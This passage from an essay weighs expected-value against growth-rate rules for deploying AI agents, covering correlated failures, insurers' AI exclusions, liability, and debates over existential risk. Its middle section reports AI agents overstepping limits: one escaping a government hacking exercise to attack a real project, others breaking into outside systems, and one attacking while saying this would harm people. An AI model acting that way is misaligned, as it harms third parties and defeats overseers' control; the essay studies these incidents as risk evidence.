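Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six smaller or older models 100 dollars and a slot machine that pays three times the stake 30 per cent of the time. Each bet loses a tenth of the stake on average, so a player who wants either the highest expected value or the fastest growth should not bet. When every bet was 10 dollars, the models went bankrupt in at most about 3 per cent of games. When they could choose stakes between 5 and 100 dollars,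 the bankruptcy rate varied by model from 5 to 72 per cent.

In a follow-up with LLaMA-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues compared letting the model choose its stake once with letting it change the stake between rounds. The model went bankrupt in 5 per cent of games when it chose one stake at the start and kept it, and in 85 per cent when it could choose again after every round. Kelly's gambler also changes the stake, betting less after a loss, but the models tended to stake a larger share of what they had left.

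Expected-value reasoning did not cause these bankruptcies. Telling the models to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and variable stakes in every model that had one, because maximising expected value in a losing game means stopping. A harder test would offer a model a bet that is favourable on average but carries a small chance of ruin, like the robot's direct route, where maximising expected value in a single round and surviving many rounds require different choices.

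## A company that runs thousands of copies of one AI agent

If a delivery company has only one robot and somebody wrecks it, the company is out of business. A company with a thousand robots can lose one and send out the others, so its yearly results stay close to the expected value. Software agents complicate this because a company often runs many copies of one model, and every copy has the same flaws.

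A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on the worst outcome. A firm uses an AI agent throughout its business. In each period the agent adds 10 per cent to the firm's value or, with probability p, causes a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of it. Without the agent, the firm's value stays the same. The firm reinvests everything, so gains and losses compound.

### Two deployment thresholds

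A manager who maximises expected value deploys the agent if the firm's expected value at the end of the period is higher than at the start:

(1 − p) × 1.10 + p × 0.01 > 1, which gives p < 0.10 / 1.09, or about 9.2 per cent

A manager who maximises long-run growth looks at the expected change in the logarithm:

(1 − p) ln 1.10 + p ln 0.01 > 0, which gives p < 0.0953 / (0.0953 + 4.605), or about 2.0 per cent

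The second threshold is lower because recovery takes time. After losing 99 per cent of its value, the firm needs about 48 good periods to recover, so it shrinks in the long run if disasters happen more often than about once every 49 periods. If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent a period, the firm's expected value rises by more than 4 per cent a period, but in the long run the firm shrinks by about 13 per cent a period.

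The two thresholds respond very differently to how much of the firm survives:

| Share of value left after a disaster | Highest p for expected value | Highest p for growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| One millionth | 9.1% | 0.7% |
| Nothing | 9.1% | 0 |

For an expected-value maximiser, losing 99 per cent of the firm's value is almost as bad as losing all but a millionth of it. For a growth maximiser, each further tenfold reduction in what remains adds another 24 good periods to the recovery. The last row shows the minus-infinity result from the economists' counterexample.

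This sensitivity makes the growth rule awkward to use in a real company. For a firm worth a billion dollars, assuming that a disaster would leave a millionth of its value (1,000 dollars) instead of a hundredth (10 million dollars) cuts the permitted risk by about two-thirds. Nobody can predict what a disaster would leave that precisely, and the firm would probably be bankrupt either way.

### Holding back a fifth of the firm

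The firm may not have to risk everything. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2 per cent and the firm exposes only a fraction f of its value to the agent, for instance by keeping it out of some subsidiaries that have their own computers and their own finances. The growth rate is then

g(f) = 0.98 ln(1 + 0.10f) + 0.02 ln(1 − 0.99f)

The method that gave Kelly's gambler his stake gives

f = 0.98 / 0.99 − 0.02 / 0.10, or about 79 per cent

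A fully exposed firm grows by about 0.1 per cent a period in the long run, compared with about 4.4 per cent for a firm with 79 per cent exposure. Over a hundred periods, which typically include two disasters, the first firm grows to 1.14 times its starting value and the second to 82 times. The second firm has lower expected growth, at 6.2 per cent a period instead of 7.8, but it keeps 22 per cent of its value after a disaster instead of 1 per cent.

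Holding something back also makes it much less important to estimate accurately how much a disaster would destroy. If a disaster destroys everything the firm has exposed, the firm still keeps the part it held back. The best exposure in that case is 78 per cent, and the firm still grows by about 4.3 per cent a period.

### When a smaller rollout does not reduce the loss

All this assumes that the loss shrinks with the rollout. Suppose instead that any copy of the agent can reach something on which the whole firm depends, so that one copy can do all the damage. A 79 per cent rollout then earns a gain of 7.9 per cent in a good period but still loses 99 per cent in a bad one:

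0.98 ln 1.079 + 0.02 ln 0.01 ≈ −0.018

The firm now shrinks by nearly 2 per cent a period, a worse result than if it had deployed the agent everywhere, because it has reduced the gain without reducing the risk.

Running fewer copies might make a disaster less likely without making it smaller. If a 79 per cent rollout cuts the chance of disaster by a fifth, to about 1.6 per cent, long-run growth is about 0.2 per cent a period, hardly better than full deployment and far below 4.4 per cent. A company planning a staged release therefore needs to know what a single copy can reach, which depends more on its permissions than on the number of users.

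A staged release can also let the company fix the agent's faults before it has much at risk, if those faults show up early and in mild forms. It doesn't help with a fault that causes a disaster the first time it appears.

### A thousand failures, one at a time or all at once

Suppose a company runs a thousand agents, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year, and each failure costs a million dollars. If the agents fail independently, the company averages one failure a year. It has none in about 37 per cent of years, and the chance of ten or more in a year is about one in ten million. The company can set aside a few million dollars and treat the failures as a running cost.

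Now suppose that every failure comes from a flaw that all the copies share. In 99.9 per cent of years no agent fails, and in the remaining 0.1 per cent all thousand fail together. The expected loss is still a million dollars a year, but the company now has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing a billion dollars, which would ruin it if that is all it is worth.

This is correlated failure, and a little of it goes a long way. If the correlation between any two agents' failures is ρ, then n agents spread the risk only as well as

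n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.01, a thousand agents are worth about 91 independent agents. At 0.1 they are worth about ten, and adding more copies can never raise that number above ten.

Independence is a disadvantage, though, if a single failure would destroy the company. The chance that at least one of a thousand independent agents fails within a year is 63 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for agents with the shared flaw.

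### How insurance can make both sides grow faster

A company that can't spread a risk within its own business can try to spread it among other companies by buying insurance. This seems odd if you compare only expected money, because an insurer can make a profit only by charging more than it expects to pay in claims. On average, the customer loses exactly what the insurer gains.

Peters and Adamou (2015) work through an example from Bernoulli in *Insurance makes wealth grow faster*. A merchant with 100,000 dollars sends a ship on a one-month journey from St. Petersburg to Amsterdam. He gains 4,000 dollars if it arrives, but he has a 5 per cent chance of losing the ship, which costs 30,000 dollars to replace. An insurer with a million dollars offers to cover both the ship and the lost profit for 1,800 dollars. If the merchant accepts, his expected gain falls from 2,300 dollars to 2,200, but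 the long-run growth rate of his wealth rises from 1.9 per cent a month to 2.2. The insurer's growth rate rises from zero to about 0.007 per cent. Any fee between about 1,728 and 2,038 dollars raises both growth rates.

Peters and Adamou add that because the merchant's expected gain is an average over many merchants who pool their results, it already includes a kind of free insurance, so a real contract looks worse by comparison. Log utility gives the same range of fees as the growth rule, so the example gives no reason to prefer the growth rule over expected utility, or the reverse.

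The insurer's wealth matters too. A large insurer can treat one ship almost as an expected-value maximiser would, because the loss is tiny compared with its wealth. But an insurer that cares only about expected profit will also sign contracts that can cost it more than its entire wealth, and sooner or later one of them will bankrupt it. According to Peters and Adamou, actual insurers avoid this by setting a risk budget, which limits the probability of going bankrupt within a given period.

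Correlated failure can make it impossible for the insurer and the merchants to agree on a fee. Suppose the insurer covers thirty such ships. If the ships face separate dangers, it can still accept about 1,728 dollars a ship. If they sail in one convoy that a storm either spares or sinks entirely, a full loss costs 1.02 million dollars, more than the insurer's starting wealth. The insurer must then charge about 4,190 dollars a ship to keep its long-run growth above zero, even though the convoy leaves its expected profit at the old price unchanged at 100 dollars a ship. The merchants will pay at most 2,038 dollars, and a safe voyage earns them only 4,000.

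### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

*Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a *Financial Times* story from November 2025, reports the view of Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon. He says insurers could absorb a loss of 400 or 500 million dollars caused by one company's agent, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused a thousand losses at once.

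AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from corporate policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents, but not events that could affect many customers simultaneously, as one would expect if its main worry were correlated losses.

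Before January 2026, most policies covered AI by default because they did not mention it. That month the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) illustrates what worries insurers with the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective run, so that one error leads to thousands of identical claims.

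More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. State regulators had approved over 80 per cent of these requests by April. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. Approval allowed insurers to exclude AI but did not require them to, and many existing policies still covered it.

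Some specialists do insure AI risks. Armilla sells cover of up to 25 million dollars per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells up to 50 million. Munich Re pays out if a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level. These limits are small compared with the possible claims. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to 300 million dollars for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a single copyright case.

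Correlation explains only part of insurers' retreat from AI coverage. CSIS also blames a lack of data on past losses and the difficulty of finding out how customers use AI. A copyright settlement has little to do with a thousand agents failing together. Insurers also cover ordinary cyber risks, even though many companies use the same software. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted many of them at once. CSIS argues that shared AI models are worse because one defect could affect thousands of unrelated businesses, with no obvious limit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest because it sells AI insurance, has put the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around 100 billion dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

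John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that blanket AI exclusions in insurance policies could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends that insurers offer full cover to customers who manage their risks well. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, in research cited by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and did little to make their customers more secure. Even if each customer managed its risks better, a flaw in the model they all use would remain.

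### How poorly anyone knows the worst outcomes

To use either deployment threshold, a company needs an estimate of p. Such estimates can be far off, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in July 2026. During a hacking exercise on a simulated network, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and attacked a real software project, but a human maintainer rejected its malicious code. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* that the episode caused no real-world harm, but treats it as serious.

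The institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. The testers, whose job is to test dangerous capabilities, had not expected this behaviour to be so extensive or so severe.

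Ten in 122 is about 8 per cent, but that is not a reliable estimate of the risk for an ordinary company. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and in some runs a faulty instruction made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. The institute says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The runs were also not fully independent, because later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online.

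Even if none of the 122 runs had gone wrong, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 2.4 per cent per run, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That would not have ruled out negative growth, which begins at a failure rate of 2.0 per cent in the invented case.

After a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts of its own models' work missed an incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases of unauthorised access to outsiders' systems and no others as severe. Four in 481 million is reassuring only if many of those transcripts gave the model an opportunity to do harm. The four cases also shared a cause, a configuration error that had connected the models to the internet during tests built by one outside partner.

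The same problem limits what a company can learn from its own agents. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that happens on average once in a thousand agent-years, the company needs about 3,000 agent-years of experience. A thousand agents that fail independently provide this in three years. But if a shared flaw makes all the copies fail together once in a thousand years, running a thousand copies for a year gives only one year of evidence, and the company would have to wait about 3,000 years for the same chance of seeing the failure.

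Asking the model is no substitute for waiting. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model into simulated versions of the original exercise. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers showed similar but less pronounced results, so a company that splits its work between two providers may get less independence than it hopes for.

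### Who pays when the firm cannot

The firm's owners can lose no more than they have invested, so if a disaster does more damage than the firm can pay for, outsiders bear the rest. The discussion so far has assumed that the firm bears all its own losses.

Suppose a firm worth 100 million dollars can deploy an agent that earns it 10 million, or with probability p does a billion dollars' worth of harm to other people. In a disaster the firm pays out everything it has and closes. The two thresholds for expected value are

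for the firm: p < 10 / (10 + 100), or about 9.1 per cent

for everyone together: p < 10 / (10 + 1,000), or about 1.0 per cent

At a 2 per cent risk, the firm gains 7.8 million dollars on average and outsiders lose 18 million. The manager's arithmetic is correct, but the manager counts only a tenth of the damage. If the harm were a hundred billion dollars, the second threshold would fall to about one in 10,000 and the first would not change. This example leaves out benefits to customers, which would raise the threshold for everyone.

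A firm that maximised its own long-run growth would refuse any risk of total ruin, which would incidentally protect outsiders, but its shareholders may not want it to pursue that goal. Suppose an investor divides her money equally among a hundred firms like the one at the start, all fully exposed to their agents at a 2 per cent risk of disaster, and rebalances her holdings after each period. If the firms fail independently, her money grows by about 7.5 per cent a period, although each firm on its own grows by only 0.1 per cent. Her return is close to the ensemble average, and it would fall if every firm held back a fifth. If all hundred firms use the same flawed model and so fail together, her money also grows by only 0.1 per cent a period.

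Contracts move losses away from developers even when nobody goes bankrupt. OpenAI's standard business terms, as CSIS quotes them, limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A business that pays $1 million a year and loses $50 million can recover at most $1 million under this clause. Developers promise to cover some copyright claims, but most other losses stay with the business that uses the model or with its customers.

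Some victims of an AI agent have no contract with the company that runs it. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to improve defences across the field. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as they do with nuclear operators. If the firm in the example had to pay a premium equal to the full expected harm, it would deploy the agent only if the risk were below about 1.0 per cent, the threshold for everyone together. But this works only if somebody can pay the billion dollars. Private insurers would not carry the whole risk of nuclear accidents or terrorism, so governments have taken on the largest losses, and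 CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI. If the state provided that cover free of charge and the firm had to insure only the first 300 million dollars of harm, the firm's threshold would be about 3.2 per cent, and taxpayers would be subsidising deployments that do more harm than good on average.

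## Double or nothing with the Earth, and the same argument about AI

An insurer can cover the loss of a ship, and a government can cover that of a nuclear plant, but nobody could cover the loss of the world. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried whether he would bet the world. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away most of his fortune. He agreed with Cowen's description of him as a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce.

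In Cowen's game, there is a 51 per cent chance that a second Earth appears and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. The player can then go double or nothing again. Just before Cowen described the game, Bankman-Fried said he felt "very strongly" that a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means valuing a gamble at exactly its expected value (transcript of *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, Conversations with Tyler, 2022). He asked to assume that the two Earths could never interact, since people might otherwise have settled the second one anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know that the offer was real. He never plainly said yes, but he didn't object when Cowen assumed he would keep playing. Cowen asked whether the St. Petersburg paradox would then lead him into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox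 into an enormously valuable existence."

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds,

expected number of Earths: 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22

chance that anything is left: 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.12 per cent, or 1 in 840

So expected value is up 22 per cent, and all of that value comes from the one case in 840 that ends with 1,024 Earths.

FTX collapsed ten months later, and a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years for defrauding its customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). At the sentencing, the judge brought up the game, calling him "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth" (Cowen, 2024, *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*). The judge also said that the customers' money was not his to use. That objection would hold at any odds, and it also applies to gambling with the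 Earth.

### Why counting later rounds does not help

Maximising lifetime expected value was enough to keep the delivery robot out of the crowd, because a wreck would have cancelled all its later earnings. The same reasoning doesn't stop Bankman-Fried from playing Cowen's game. The robot earned the same 90 points on every trip, whereas each win in the game doubles everything, including the stake for later rounds. A round that raises expected value by 2 per cent on its own therefore still raises it by 2 per cent however many rounds follow, so someone who maximises the expected number of Earths over ten rounds will play all ten.

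If the game has no last round, no plan has the highest expected value, so the rule can't be followed. For any plan that stops after a certain number of rounds, a plan to play one more has a higher expected value. But a plan that never stops leaves nothing, with probability one.

The growth rule refuses the first round, but it refuses any chance of losing everything, so this reveals nothing about whether 49 per cent is too high. (If a player could stake part of the Earth, Kelly's formula would have him stake 2 per cent of it.)

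### What a second Earth is worth

Someone who maximises expected utility can turn Cowen down without any infinite penalty. If an empty universe counts as zero, one round is worth playing only if

0.51 × u(2 Earths) > u(1 Earth)

so the second Earth must add at least 96 per cent as much value as the first. Anyone who thinks it adds less should refuse. One reason to think so is that the people on the new Earth would not be the people who vanished from the old one. For everybody alive today, each round cuts the chance of survival to about a half and offers nothing in return except the knowledge that others may exist.

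Bankman-Fried had reasons for treating value as proportional. Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, traces them through his interviews and a series of posts on Twitter from 2020. A rich person gains little from a second billion dollars, but ending malaria or preventing nuclear war could absorb trillions, so he thought that a donor's second billion does as much good as the first. In one post he considered a bet with a 10 per cent chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Kelly's rule would have someone with 100,000 dollars risk about 10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would risk more like 50,000, because his utility was closer to linear. (With truly linear utility, he should have risked all of it.)

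Constantin replies that large donations do have diminishing returns. The first million dollars given to an organisation pays for its best project, and the tenth million pays for something less urgent. Constantin is right about donations, but the argument applies poorly to a second Earth. A second planet with eight billion people would come much closer to duplicating the good of the first than the tenth million dollars does.

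Diminishing returns also give only limited protection, because Cowen could offer a larger prize. Suppose a player values Earths by the square root of their number. She would accept a risk of up to 29 per cent to double the Earth, so she refuses at 49 per cent. But she values a million Earths a thousand times as much as one, and for that prize she would accept even a 99 per cent risk of losing everything. Only a ceiling on value prevents this. If no number of Earths could be worth more than 1.25 times as much as one, she would never accept a risk above 20 per cent, whatever the prize. Such a ceiling gives a deployment threshold between Bankman-Fried's and the growth rule's zero, but anyone who uses one has to say where it is and defend it.

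### Alexander's bet on civilization

A year after the interview, two bloggers argued about AI in much the same terms. *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, defended the development of large language models. Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, said he constantly thought about the example of nuclear power. He argued that the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 80s were certain they were saving the world, but that by making nuclear energy slow and expensive to build, they forced the world to burn more fossil fuel and so helped bring about the climate crisis.

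The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander agreed about nuclear power but disagreed about what followed for AI. His reply, *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), starts from the premise that science and technology are very good bets. Some have gone badly, such as leaded petrol and the drug thalidomide, but society mostly recovered, and the gains far outweigh the losses.

Alexander next argues that nobody should stake everything, even on a very good bet. He imagines a gambler who guesses coin flips correctly 75 per cent of the time. If she bets all her money on each of five flips, she has a 76 per cent chance of ending with nothing, so she should follow Kelly's rule and bet half of what she has each time.

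Alexander says that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world "is betting 100%". He compares two civilizations. One tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly. A handful of people die in accidents, and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. The other tries ten technologies like AI at the same odds. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance and a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that everyone dies.

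This argument explains well why a good record with ordinary technologies is not a reason to risk the world. Losses from ordinary technologies can be averaged against the gains because people survive to enjoy the gains. But the part of the argument based on the Kelly criterion is weaker than it looks.

### Where the analogy with Kelly fails

Kelly's rule sets the size of a stake, and Alexander's gambler avoids betting everything because betting half is better. A technology that can only be built or not built doesn't allow a partial stake, so following the growth rule would mean never building it if there were any chance of it destroying everything. Alexander doesn't accept that. He remarks that the first vaccination might have had a 0.000000001 per cent chance of creating a germ that killed everyone, and he doesn't think the inventor should have stopped. He also finds it depressing to imagine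 that nobody would ever try to build AI. So for him some risks are small enough to take, but Kelly's formula doesn't provide a cutoff for them.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that Kelly's rule favours AI research, because the research consists of many separate bets, such as a chess program or an image generator. A good gambler raises her stakes as her wealth grows and lowers them after losses. The argument is sound if failures show up early and stay small. But Alexander had already given a reason to doubt that they will. A faulty aeroplane crashes, whereas a faulty AI might appear to work well until there were millions of copies. A long run of successes would then be poor evidence that the next system was safe.

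Other commenters object that refusing a technology also stakes everything, and that giving up AI is unlike leaving a casino because a country cannot be sure its rivals will give it up too. Separately, other dangers could still destroy a world without AI.

Much also depends on the even odds that Alexander chose for his comparison:

| Risk of extinction per technology | Chance of surviving ten |
|---|---|
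| 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 2% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

An 82 per cent chance that humanity survives is terrible, but it is hundreds of times better than 1 in 1,024. The comparison also assumes ten such gambles. There may be only one dangerous step, in which case a civilization facing even odds would survive half the time. That would still be an appalling risk, but the 1 in 1,024 figure would not apply.

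Repetition may matter less than it seems for another reason. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, a forum post, argues that someone who dislikes maximising expected money over many bets must dislike it for a single bet too, and that the problem lies in the utility function. For Cowen's game this is nearly right. Suppose a player who maximises expected utility refuses to commit to ten rounds. Then 1,024 Earths must be worth less than 840 times as much as one Earth to her, so at least one of the ten doublings isn't worth its 49 per cent risk. It need not be the first, because she could consistently play once, win a second Earth and stop. But she can't consistently accept every round as it comes and reject the series as a whole. Repetition makes the consequences of linear utility easy to see, and a person who finds them unacceptable should reconsider the single bet.

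### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In the same post, Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confesses that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

Aaronson's 2 per cent is a deployment threshold where the gain is learning the answers. Putting 0.02 into the formula p < G / (G + L) gives a loss 49 times as large as the gain, so he values the answers at about a fiftieth of what extinction would destroy. For the eight billion people now alive, a 2 per cent risk means an expected loss of over 160 million lives. Few governments would take that risk because of one person's curiosity, and Aaronson offers the figure as a confession about himself, not as a proposal that they should.

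He says curiosity and wonder are a central part of his answer. He thinks a model smart enough to be terrifying should also be smart enough to prove deep results such as the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. His other reasons are more practical. By early 2023, a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. Banning such models would require force or relentless social pressure. If people called every rude chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening before the real dangers arrived. AI might also help with climate change and other crises, so he wanted to see what happened when someone tried.

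Many readers took the 0.02 for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. He corrected this a few weeks later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, though his actual estimate happened to be the same. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction at around 2 per cent, and the chance that it plays a central role in saving humanity at about the same or higher. He concluded that research should go ahead "with extreme caution". Later that March, a public letter called for a pause in training the largest models. Aaronson had not signed it when he wrote *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, in which he said that the story leading from GPT-5 to the death of everyone had too many gaps for him, and that he could equally well imagine one that ended with the world saved.

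A commenter on the first post thought that the risk could not reasonably be below 30 per cent, and that Aaronson ought therefore to oppose the technology by his own parameter. That follows if one accepts the 30 per cent. Aaronson and Alexander disagree little about the decision itself. Aaronson would refuse the bargain at the even odds in Alexander's comparison, since the risk is 25 times his limit, and Alexander would let the vaccination go ahead at one in 100 billion. Their dispute is mostly about the probability, so a better decision rule would not settle it.

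The prize can also shrink while a person's limit on risk stays the same. Aaronson's bargain delivers all the answers at once, but if existing AI can find some of them, a more dangerous system would add only the rest. Someone who would accept a 2 per cent risk for all the answers should accept less for the remaining ones.

### Taleb's precautionary principle

Some people would refuse to name any number. Taleb and colleagues hold that cost-benefit analysis does not apply to ruin. Under their precautionary principle, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to the public worldwide unless the people proposing it show with scientific near-certainty that it is safe. They apply the principle only to irreversible harm that could spread through the whole system, and they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local damage, however large.

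Nuclear power therefore passes, at least in small quantities, because an accident damages one region and scientists have studied the risks for decades. Taleb and colleagues, Alexander and Aaronson all reject a blanket ban on it, although Taleb and colleagues would worry about using it on a very large scale. Genetically modified crops fail because they can cross with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control.

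Taleb and colleagues respond to the objection that such a rule would forbid crossing the road by pointing out that a pedestrian's death does not spread to other people, and that every human life ends anyway. They call it an "inappropriate ego trip" to equate risking one's own life with risking civilization. This is a better answer than the growth rule can give, because it identifies which kinds of ruin deserve special treatment. They also say that arguing modified crops will prevent famine is no different from urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They argue that doubts about the scientific models should make people more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

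They argue that ruin should be left out of cost-benefit analysis because its harm lasts forever and is therefore infinite, while gains are "necessarily finite". The claim about gains doesn't follow. A technology that permanently improved life, or that protected humanity from some other disaster, would also affect every later generation. Added up over all future time in the same way, its benefits would be infinite too, and neither side could outweigh the other. Commenters on a post by the statistician Gelman (2015) raised this objection. They also pointed out that if the total value of the future is finite, ruin only cuts it short, and ordinary expected value still works.

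It may still give a very strict answer. Suppose extinction would cost humanity a million good years and a new technology would bring benefits worth a hundred. The deployment threshold is then 100 / 1,000,100, or about one in 10,000. A planner using that threshold would reject nearly everything Taleb and colleagues want to reject, but could still approve the first vaccination.

Gelman is sympathetic to the precautionary principle because it takes correlated risks seriously, but he distrusts phrases such as "burden of proof" and "scientific near-certainty", which seem to count only one side of a bet. Readers also asked how strong a suspicion has to be before the principle applies. People once sued to stop a particle collider, fearing it would make a black hole and destroy the Earth. Taleb and colleagues would judge by how far the harm could spread, without computing a probability, but an imaginative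 enough critic can describe a path to global harm from almost anything.

The paper by Taleb and colleagues is about crops and doesn't discuss AI. Its test would flag an AI system whose copies could spread across the world's computers, but not one that could damage only the company using it. Taleb and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, barriers that keep a failure local, so that people can experiment and learn from mistakes. For AI, a working barrier would reduce the risk and also turn an all-or-nothing bet into one whose size somebody can choose, so Kelly's advice would then apply. They are suspicious of adding a new technology to ward off an existing threat, because the technology may bring systemic risks of its own.

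### When staking everything is the safest choice

All these arguments for caution assume that a player who refuses the bet keeps what she has, which isn't always true. Suppose all 1,024 people in a town carry a parasite that is certain to kill them unless they are cured. A pharmacist cures one randomly chosen resident for each gold coin, and the town has one coin. He also offers a bet at Cowen's odds, with a 51 per cent chance of doubling all the town's coins and a 49 per cent chance of losing them.

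If the town spends its coin now, each resident has a 1 in 1,024 chance of survival. If it bets everything ten times in a row, it has a 1 in 840 chance of winning enough coins to cure everybody, so each resident's chance rises to 1 in 840. Every one of them has a selfish reason to vote for the gamble. These are exactly the numbers from the game with the Earth, but there each round lowered the survival chances of everyone alive. (A resident who cared only that somebody should survive would still spend the coin at once.)

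Staking everything is best here only because the pharmacist sets the size of the bet. If the town could instead bet one coin at a time for as long as it liked, it would have about a 4 per cent chance of saving everyone, and the betting would take nearly 2,000 bets on average. If it could bet hundredths of a coin, the chance would rise to 98 per cent, but it would need about five million bets, probably too many to finish in time to treat the parasite.

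In gambling theory, bold play means betting as much as you can use to reach a target. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that it gives the best chance of reaching the target in an unfavourable game of simple even-money bets. In a favourable game with no time limit, the best strategy is to always bet the minimum. According to *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, Dubins later showed that bold play may not be the best strategy even in an unfavourable game if the chance of winning depends on how much money the gambler has.

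A deadline can make large bets sensible in a favourable game too. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, consider a player with 100 dollars who needs 200 and wins 60 per cent of her even-money bets. (Ekhad is Zeilberger's computer, which he lists as a co-author.) If she bets everything, she succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If she bets about a tenth of her money each time, she succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, but it takes her 45 rounds on average. Now suppose she owes the 200 dollars to a loan shark who will kill her if she doesn't pay after T rounds. Ekhad and Zeilberger find her best stake by working backwards from the deadline. If f(i, T) is her best chance of survival with i dollars and T rounds left, then

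f(i, T) = the largest value, over all stakes x, of 0.6 f(i + x, T − 1) + 0.4 f(i − x, T − 1)

If she can divide her money finely, the answers for 100 dollars are

| Rounds before the deadline | Best first stake | Best chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 60% |
| 3 | $50 | 65% |
| 11 | $25 | 75% |
| 101 | $8 | 98% |

Under Kelly's rule, she would stake 20 dollars on the first bet whatever the deadline. With one round left, she would certainly die if she bet that amount, and with 101 rounds it is more than she needs to risk. Having more rounds helps her far more than betting boldly.

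The blogger Zvi (2018), in *The Art of the Overbet*, gives cases from business in which losing is no worse than doing nothing. Fred Smith, the founder of FedEx, is said to have gambled 5,000 dollars when the company could not pay for fuel, and to have won 27,000. The company would have failed without fuel, so he had little to lose. Zvi applies the same reasoning to humanity, arguing that if you believe everyone's fate depends on reaching some threshold, you should commit everything you have, however bad the odds.

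The argument about AI depends almost entirely on that "if". Bold play requires that disaster is almost certain without the gamble, that it will come soon, and that no smaller or slower bet would do. Cowen's Earth met none of these conditions, since nothing threatened it and Bankman-Fried could have kept it by declining to play. Anyone who justifies a large risk from AI by the dangers of a world without it has to show how large those dangers are and how soon they will arrive. The timing matters because a distant deadline leaves room for smaller bets, as when the woman who owes the loan shark has a hundred rounds left and stakes 8 dollars.

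## Jones's planner: faster growth at a yearly risk of extinction

Aaronson admitted that his 2 per cent limit reflected his own curiosity. The Stanford economist Charles Jones derives a similar limit from what people will pay to stay alive. In Jones's model, set out in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) and published in a journal the next year as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, about five times the American average since the 1870s. Each year the AI runs, there is also a chance that everybody dies. A planner, an imaginary official in economic theory who maximises the expected total of everyone's utility, decides how long to run it.

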